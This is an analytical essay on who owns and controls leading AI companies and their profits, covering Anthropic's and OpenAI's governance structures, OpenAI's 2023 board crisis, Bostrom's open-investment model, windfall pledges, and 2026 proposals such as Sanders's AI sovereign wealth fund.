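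AI could also bring in a great deal of money from abroad. If a company in one country replaced office workers in twenty others, most of its customers would be foreign, and its home government would be taxing income that looked much like oil revenue. How well Beblawi's conditions fit depends on the arrangement:

| Beblawi's condition | Gulf oil state | State taxing many private AI owners | State that owns the leading AI and sells it abroad |
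|---|---|---|---|
| Rents dominate the economy | Yes | Possibly, if competition leaves large profits | Probably |
| They come mainly from abroad | Yes | Only if most customers are foreign | Yes |
| Few people produce them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The government is the main recipient | Yes | No, the owners are | Yes |

The history of oil gives Goldstein and Salib some support. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy while private companies kept most of the profits, but strong harm once governments took those profits. However, the companies were mostly foreign, and they left host governments with much less money than a heavy tax on AI would raise. Governments also took only about a decade to seize control of the industry. Goldstein and Salib think it a safeguard that a democracy could expropriate an AI company that grew too powerful, but expropriation protects the public only if the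 public controls the government that carries it out. Many of the governments that expropriated oil companies were dictatorships, and they used the money to stay in power.

Nayebi draws a more hopeful lesson from the funds of Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi, which is that governments can turn concentrated profits into public wealth if they invest and govern well. An AI fund could own part of the data centres or collect royalties on scarce computing power. But competent management can preserve the money whether or not citizens control it. Norway's fund answers to an elected parliament, while Abu Dhabi's answers to a ruling family.

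### What a handful of cases cannot prove

Many people would like to follow Norway's example in handling its oil wealth, but it is hard to know which part of it to copy. The Intelligence Curse quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and active media. Norway's case alone can't show whether its oil fund kept politics healthy or survived because politics already were. Alaska's example is also hard to copy, because the state belongs to a larger country whose courts and army its governor does not control.

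The outcomes are also easier to explain now than they would have been to predict. If Intelsat had collapsed in 1970, historians would probably blame the American majority, and if Russia had become a prosperous democracy, they might credit the vouchers. Studies that compare many cases, like those of oil, are less prone to this kind of hindsight, but there have been too few voucher schemes or satellite treaties to study that way.

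Rulers in all these cases still needed people. Gulf monarchs needed soldiers, Yeltsin needed votes, and the United States needed other countries to accept its ground stations. Statistics from oil states can't show what happens when rulers don't need people, because the rulers of every country in the data always have.

These arrangements are also too recent for us to learn much from them about permanent decisions. Suppose a fund's rules had a 1 per cent chance of being overturned each year. They would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving for 40 years, roughly as long as Alaska has paid its dividend, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 500.

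## AI companies: leaders, boards and shareholders

The leading AI companies already have rules about who controls them, some only months old. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Someone who owns 10 per cent of the stock has 10 per cent of the votes and gets 10 per cent of any profits the company pays out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all loosened the link between ownership and control, and at each of them one person or a handful of people hold the deciding votes.

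### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold stock to the public in November 2026. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people the company materially affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the US financial regulator. A bookkeeper who loses her job to Claude is presumably one of those people. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting her interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

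The filing describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
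| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company warned in its filing that Class A shareholders' votes will usually not affect the result. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Both hold Class N stock, so a single share sold to the public for $83 carries more votes than Amazon's billions of shares.

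Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock. That would leave them with about 2 per cent of the profits and at least 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

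The founders can't choose the whole board, because the trust elects the other four directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

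The trustees have a better claim than the founders to speak for the public, since they gain nothing from a high stock price. But the public has no part in choosing them. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so the trust's power depends partly on whether employees would side with the founders in a dispute, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

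### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a business in 2019 and turned that business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the stock and Microsoft 27 per cent. The foundation also has special stock, called Class N, that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the foundation could sell its whole 26 per cent and still choose the board. An article in Fortune (2026) says the foundation "ceded 74% control", but this confuses a share of the profits with a say in how the company is run. Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but that stock carries no votes.

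The foundation kept these powers because two state officials insisted. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, made them a condition of not opposing the restructuring (Delaware News, 2025). The company's directors must also ignore profit when they make decisions about safety and security. A binding agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) protects the foundation's special stock from changes to the company's charter. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

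OpenAI calls this the strongest "mission-focused governance" in the industry. It is strong on paper, but much depends on who sits on the two boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the boards had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring, and that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive. A director who approves a risky release on the company's board is unlikely to block it on the foundation's. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote there.

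OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the public cannot vote for directors of either board. The attorneys general come closest to representing the public. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition includes more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, say that California's attorney general has confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) list what OpenAI should disclose so that outsiders can check whether it is keeping its agreements. The company may disclose more if it lists its stock. It submitted a confidential filing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

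### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had a clear legal right to do it. The nonprofit controlled the business, Altman had no direct stake in it, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote the directors out.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had been about to sell stock in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which might not have gone ahead if everyone left. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

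One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

In selectorate theory, a leader's winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Altman's was formally a majority of the directors, but in practice it was his staff and his largest investor. The directors could dismiss him, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement.

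A single case can't show that boards never win such fights. OpenAI's directors explained very little at the time, and they might have kept more of the staff's support if they had set out their evidence. Employees could also threaten to quit over a chief executive they distrusted. Threats against either a board or a chief executive would no longer work once AI could do the employees' jobs.

According to a later Fortune article (2026), only three for-profit companies have ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's independent board came into open conflict with the company's owner, Unilever, which it accused of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. As at OpenAI, the people with formal powers over the company's mission found that someone else controlled the money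 and the jobs.

### Control with a small stake

Meta, the owner of Facebook and developer of the Muse models, has no trust or foundation above its board. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls it through stock with ten votes per share, while the public's stock has one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's stock, each of his shares has *k* votes, and everybody else's shares have one. Then:

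Founder's fraction of the votes = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

He has a majority if *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, he needs just over 9 per cent of the stock, and with a thousand he needs about 0.1 per cent. Zuckerberg owned about 13 per cent of Meta in 2025, so the formula gives him about 60 per cent of the votes, close to his actual 61 per cent. Most of Meta's other shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for one vote per share, but his votes have defeated the proposals.

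Such arrangements are now common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders may manage better when outsiders can't remove them, or perhaps only founders of very promising companies can get such terms. Either way, investors don't seem to have lost money by giving up their votes. Ritter's figures don't measure how the companies treated anyone else.

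Anthropic's founders need even less stock than Zuckerberg does to keep their voting power, because their special share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote however little other stock they own. But they can elect fewer than half of Anthropic's directors, while Zuckerberg can elect Meta's entire board.

### Selling stock to the world

The best-developed case for giving investors the say is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In his model, one or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy their stock, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or tax them punitively.

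Bostrom's main reason is that courts already know how to protect property, while a new world body for AI would have to earn people's trust from scratch. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the model. A rival government could buy part of the leading company instead of racing against it. Because the present system resembles this model, countries could adopt it quickly if AGI arrived soon.

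Bostrom also argues that investment would be fairer than a national project. Only 4.2 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so if the American government owned AGI, the other 95.8 per cent would own none of it. If Americans held equal stakes, the Gini coefficient of ownership would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the Gini coefficient of stock ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. Investment would therefore spread AGI's profits slightly more evenly, and taxes in many countries would spread them further.

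This comparison is more convincing for profits than for control. Bostrom's plan allows for several classes of stock. As an illustration, he gives Class A one vote per share, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A, while Class C could go to founders and other key parties. Suppose a company issues the amounts below and pays out $1,000 per share:

| Class | Shares | Profit received | Portion of profit | Votes | Portion of votes |
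|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | 95.1% | 1,000,000 | 28.6% |
| B | 50,000 | $50 million | 4.8% | 500,000 | 14.3% |
| C | 2,000 | $2 million | 0.2% | 2,000,000 | 57.1% |

The Class C holders get one dollar in every 526 but can outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his model doesn't require it, so a million people could own most of an AI company without any say in what it does.

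Even with one vote per share, people without savings would have almost no influence. A share of Anthropic cost $83 at the offering, nearly a month's income for someone living on $3 a day. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have less under an American government project or a private American company. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy stock for people who can't afford it and let them decide democratically how to vote the shares.

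His other defence is that governments don't always represent their citizens, because voters have no say in projects kept secret from them. Only a few leaders in Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and even they knew little about it. Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom described the model as a kind of double veto, because the company and the host government would both have to favour a plan for it to go ahead. The government could forbid the company to sell a dangerous system, and the company could refuse to build software for a president who wanted to track political opponents. In a government project, the president's order would be enough to get that software built.

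Two vetoes are safer than one only if their holders are independent of each other. A chief executive who wants contracts and a president who wants obedient software might easily agree. Foreign workers who lost their jobs to the company's AI would hold neither veto. They could ask their own governments to ban the company's products, lobby Washington or buy its stock. Bostrom mentions all three options, but they would give the workers much less power than a veto.

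### Whether founders deserve the windfall

Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, because he thought a new AI company would make a catastrophe more likely. The November 2026 offering valued it at more than a thousand times as much, although stock sales after the first round diluted the first investors' holdings.

Dai objects that Bostrom's plan would legitimise a huge windfall, and perhaps extra influence over the whole future, for founders and early investors who Dai thinks have raised the risk of human extinction. He argues that rewarding them for this would be unfair and would encourage others to take similar risks.

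Bostrom replied that the economy doesn't normally match people's income to their effect on such risks. Founders and investors put in their time and money under the existing rules, and he thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned. People who disapprove could praise them less. Governments could also tax them more, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on income above $1 trillion. For someone with an income of $1.5 trillion, that would raise $50 billion, or about $6 for each person alive. Bostrom would allow much heavier taxes, but not rates close to 100 per cent, which would amount to confiscation.

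His reply supports a claim to profits better than a claim to control. Someone who bought stock in 2021 could reasonably expect the law to protect her dividends, but she had no similar reason to expect a say in whether strangers keep their incomes or who owns the resources of other planets. A government could respect her investment and still limit what shareholders can decide by vote.

Heavier taxes also wouldn't fully fix the incentive problem Dai raises. A founder who could make $1 trillion by taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would still keep $400 billion after a 60 per cent tax if he succeeded. Strict rules set before the danger arises, or liability for near misses, would deter him better.

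### What gifts give and what they leave out

Owners can also choose to give money away. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. Signing early would cost a company little, because it would probably never earn that much, and the promise might win it goodwill from governments, customers and staff.

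Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, and a company has promised 20 per cent of any profit above 1 per cent of world output, or $1.2 trillion. If its profit were $2 trillion, it would owe 20 per cent of the extra $800 billion, which is $160 billion, or $20 for every person alive.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to the nonprofit. In 2025, before it had earned any profits to which the limit could apply, OpenAI replaced the limit with ordinary stock and gave the nonprofit its 26 per cent stake. The stake might be worth more to the nonprofit than the old promise. But the promise was supposed to benefit humanity, and only two attorneys general represented the public when OpenAI renegotiated it.

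By late 2026, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation had committed large sums to public benefit. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund with 5 per cent of the company's stock. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent the company's value rises above a set baseline. At the offering price, the fund's initial stock was worth about $70 billion, or just under $9 for each person alive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's stock to public benefit. Neowin reports that the OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

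These gifts could do a lot of good, partly because a foundation could send money to displaced workers in any country, while a national government usually pays only its own residents. Anthropic mentions direct payments to particular groups of people as one possible use of its fund.

Recipients would share in the fund but, as with any philanthropy, have no say in it. When Anthropic announced the fund, it did not say who would oversee it. Anthropic owns the fund outright, and its board decides whether the fund grows. The fund's 5 per cent stake is Class N stock, which would give displaced workers no votes in the company even if they ran the fund themselves.

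Founders have been much slower to give away control than money. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper suggested a conditional contract, under which the largest owners of AI companies would give up some of their power only if the others did the same. This would remove the worry that a generous founder who gives up power will leave a less generous rival in control of the future. AI companies have also proposed public funds, which would at least let governments make the decisions about payments.

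### Whether company rules suit political power

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue against leaving AGI to a private company because corporate governance was never designed to control political power and nobody has tested it for that purpose. Company law mostly protects investors from dishonest or careless managers. It can give outsiders few rights because they have other protections: customers can buy elsewhere, workers can change jobs, and the state stops companies from using force. Those protections would fail if one company's machines did most of the work and were stronger than the police.

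If the company's AI obeyed only the chief executive, he could become an autocrat. If it obeyed the company's official procedures, he might still outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once he had AGI. Even if he did none of these things, the largest shareholders would have power over everybody else while representing a small fraction of society. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore think a government should lead the AGI project, since democracy is the best way anyone has tried of controlling political power.

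MacAskill and Hadshar also recognise that a private company is less likely than a government to gain such power, because its home government starts with far more force and can watch the company and take it over. They expect this to happen. But a government that stepped in during an emergency would probably act hastily and without other countries, so they would prefer it to lead from the beginning. They acknowledge that other considerations might outweigh this one.

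Bostrom and Forethought agree that the host government could overpower a company for some time. Bostrom wants the government to limit its own power to do so, while Forethought wants it to take charge openly, preferably with other democracies. Forethought's approach looks better if elections and courts can still restrain the government. If a president were ignoring elections and courts, a company that could refuse his orders might be one of the few remaining checks on him.

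### How someone could capture an AI company

A chief executive can gain power without breaking any rules. In early October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, one of the trust's four seats on the board had been empty since a director resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and that the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had given him this deciding vote by not filling the seat. Outsiders couldn't easily judge how well the trust could resist him, because the agreement that governs it was not public.

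Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This requirement may be a better safeguard against capture than a vote at the annual meeting, because it covers control of the AI itself. But it works only if the trustees would find out when someone secretly transferred a model or changed its instructions.

Large investors can have influence without votes. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its job offer helped reverse the board's decision. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply it with chips and computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Zinner calculates that about $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Contracts with suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on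 their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance the rent and has bought about $1 billion of stock. Zinner notes that none of this shows a supplier has pressured the company, but a company that needs one supplier's chips to stay in business may find it hard to refuse that supplier's requests, whatever its charter allows.

Governments can pressure companies too. In 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The case is some evidence for Bostrom's double veto, since the company refused and a court protected it, though that protection depended on the government's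 willingness to obey the court.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California also used state power to change how an AI company runs itself, and few people would call that capture. The attorneys general published their conditions, based them on existing charity law and gained nothing from them personally. A general law would be even safer, because it would be harder for officials to use against a company they disliked. For example, the law professors Fan and Nguyen propose requiring every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board.

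Bostrom suggests spreading a company's data centres across several countries to protect it against seizure by its host government. If the host broke its promises, the other governments could seize the machines on their territory or perhaps switch them off remotely. That would make the host more cautious, but the company would have to trust several governments instead of one.

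## Governments and voters: the 2026 proposals for public stakes

Founders, trustees and large investors hold most of the votes at the leading AI companies. In 2026, American politicians and some of the companies proposed giving the public stakes ranging from 5 per cent of one company to half of every large AI company. These plans would give people a share of the gains, but most leave it unclear who would vote the public's stock.

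### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Each company would issue new shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, so an investor who owned 10 per cent of it would be left with 5 per cent. If a company later issued more shares, for instance to pay its staff, it would owe the government an equal number. Sanders's office says the fund would be worth $7 trillion, based on current company valuations (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

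The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would therefore have to hand over stock, as would chatbot developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. By comparison, the telephone monopoly AT&T took two years to carry out its split when the US government broke it up in the 1980s.

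Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them, choosing only from lists written by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would write four lists, for the chair and for seats representing labour, AI expertise and national security. The Speaker of the House would write the other three, for the vice-chair, an experienced fund manager and a privacy expert. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve for five years, could not own stock in the companies, and could not work for those companies for five years after leaving.

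These rules protect the commission best when different parties control Congress and the White House. If one party held the presidency, the Senate and the House, its leaders would write all seven lists. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name. It also doesn't stagger the first terms, so one president could appoint the whole commission at once. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has recently been hostile to such limits. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two boards that handle employment disputes while those members challenged their dismissals.

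Each company would have to issue new shares in every class it already had, so the public's half of the stock would normally give the commission half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, would have about 30.5 per cent in a separate Meta AI company with the same share structure. Half the votes is just short of a majority, but many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would probably win most contests on its own.

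OpenAI and Anthropic would be harder cases. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, and Anthropic's trust elects most of its board through a single share. If the commission received an equal amount of that stock, neither it nor the existing holder could outvote the other, and the bill doesn't specify how they would settle a disagreement. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, points out that it would override company bylaws and the shareholder votes usually required to issue new stock.

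The commission would also place representatives on company boards. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months.

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill might make that difficult. It forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct. Suppose the commission wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by a year. Voting for both delays could count as coordination, while delaying only one would send its customers to the other. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this problem.

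The Senate bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, but does not require it to. Five per cent of a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each person in the United States. Congress could pay this out in cash or spend it on health care, education, housing and the environment.

The fund might not have money to pay out at first. It could not make payments that required it to sell its stock, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. If the companies paid out 1 per cent of their value a year, roughly what large American companies pay, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. The fund would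 hold only AI company stock, so if the companies' value halved, the most it could pay would halve too.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it passes before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it.

### Government stakes under President Trump

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. In June 2026 he told reporters about possible arrangements "where the American public essentially becomes a partner" in AI. He has also said that his own voters and Sanders's had similar economic views (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed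 for giving Americans stock in AI companies.

Trump's administration has made other deals without one. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The shares carry votes, but the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Trump had already put pressure on the company without votes two weeks before the deal, when he publicly demanded that its chief executive resign.

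In 2025 Trump approved US Steel's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in return for a government "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. When US Steel planned to stop work at a plant in Illinois that year, the administration threatened to use the veto and the company backed down. This probably saved jobs, but the president and his officials made the decision, and neither Congress nor voters had any formal part in it.

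In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of its stock. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea with Trump and his commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Tom's Hardware. He wanted other developers to contribute similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

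At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. If the government paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value each year, each American would get about $6 a year.

Axios mentions "Trump accounts" as one way to distribute the stock. Congress created these investment accounts for children in 2025, and the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Under current rules the accounts hold index funds, whose managers normally vote the shares. A child could own a little of OpenAI without any say in it, and an adult with no children would get nothing unless Congress expanded the program.

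In October 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. The administration had signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies in late September, but it covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### What OpenAI and Amodei propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* presents the fund as a way to spread ownership as income moves from wages to capital.

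OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory, and invites others to choose among them through the democratic process. It had received more than 400 responses by June, and it offered research grants of up to $100,000 and free use of its models. When it later announced new grants, OpenAI wrote that technology companies alone should not make these choices. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) was unimpressed, and noted that the document came out as the company faced growing competition and prepared to sell stock to the public.

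Altman also met Sanders in June, at Altman's request. He told Sanders that he wanted the public to own stock in AI companies but couldn't support 50 per cent, according to Cappelletti and Kim. Sanders objected to Altman's version over control as much as the size of the stake, telling reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers taxes to ownership. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, begins with measures to slow job losses, such as insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would pay for long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts. The Sanders bill lists Anthropic among its industry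 supporters because the company had earlier suggested sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, but the essay doesn't propose one.

Amodei would give the government a say in another way, by letting it block AI models that fail safety tests. Independent testers would have to examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only over these risks, so officials couldn't use this power to prevent layoffs or change how a company spent its profits.

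Anthropic published a draft law on testing alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support its proposals. In September, by contrast, the vice president praised the White House's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The September accord also provides for audits, but the companies agreed to them voluntarily.

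### South Korea's version

In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, then the leader of South Korea's main opposition party, imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia. Private investors would own 70 per cent of it and the public would own 30 per cent, which might let citizens pay less tax. His opponents called this socialism. Lee's side answered that the state would invest early and wouldn't confiscate anything. Lee won the presidency three months later, and his government set up a fund of 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) to invest in AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years.

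Taiwan set a precedent for this approach in 1987, when its government provided almost half of the starting capital for the chipmaker TSMC, of which it still owns about 6 per cent. Buying stock early is fairer to other shareholders than taking it later, because the state pays for what it gets. But taxpayers lose money if the company fails, and few countries are likely to have a company like Nvidia or TSMC to invest in.

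### Who would have the say

| Proposal | What the public would get | Who would vote the stock | Who would set the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half the stock of every large AI company | Seven commissioners | Congress |
| OpenAI's offer to the Trump administration | Perhaps 5 per cent of OpenAI, and of other developers if they agreed | Probably the executive, or fund managers if the stock went into personal accounts | Undecided |
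| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A stake for every citizen | Left to the democratic process | Left to the democratic process |
| Amodei's essay | Income support or capital accounts, paid for by taxes | Existing shareholders | Congress |
| Lee's 30 per cent | Part of a future Korean company | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these proposals lets citizens vote directly on what an AI company does, though they could. Some large investment firms already let customers choose how to vote the shares in their index funds, and a public fund could do the same for any citizen who wanted to take part. Most people probably wouldn't vote, so the fund would also need a default, such as following the commission's recommendation.

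### Owning and regulating the same company

A government that owns stock in a company has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. Suppose regulators must decide whether OpenAI may release a model that would raise the company's value by 10 per cent, or $85 billion. Approval would add $4.25 billion to the value of a 5 per cent government stake, or $42.5 billion to a 50 per cent stake. Axios raised this problem when it reported OpenAI's offer. According to Tom's Hardware, the offer came days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model.

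Supporters could reply that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. Federal corporate tax takes 21 per cent of profits, so another 5 per cent would change the incentive only slightly. This argument works for a small stake but is weak for a stake of half the stock. How directly the money depends on a decision also matters. In 2025 the administration blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China, then allowed the sales later that year in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, which did nothing to reduce any security risk the chips posed.

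Some evidence suggests that regulators treat public bodies more gently than private ones. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental and drinking-water laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. The effect might be weaker for AI companies, because they would still have private shareholders who would lose money if a dangerous product led to lawsuits. But it might also be stronger, because the federal government could gain $42.5 billion from its stake in AI companies, far more than it could from a city's water department.

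Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could still use other money, and it would be under pressure to do so once 340 million people expected a yearly payment.

Officials might also use their votes for partisan ends. They could press a company to build data centres in states that their party needed to win, or to change how its chatbot answered questions about the president. The commission's published votes might expose pressure over data centres, but a phone call to a director would leave no such record. Governments can also put pressure on companies they don't own a stake in. The Department of War had no stake in Anthropic when it penalised the company for limiting military use of its models.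 A court overturned that penalty, but the Sanders bill would stop anyone from suing the commission's directors for advancing its goals.

Bostrom argued that AI companies should be left in private hands because a company and its host government could then each veto a dangerous plan. Public ownership weakens this protection, because the government's appointees would also hold half the company's votes. A president who wanted software for tracking opponents might then meet much less resistance.

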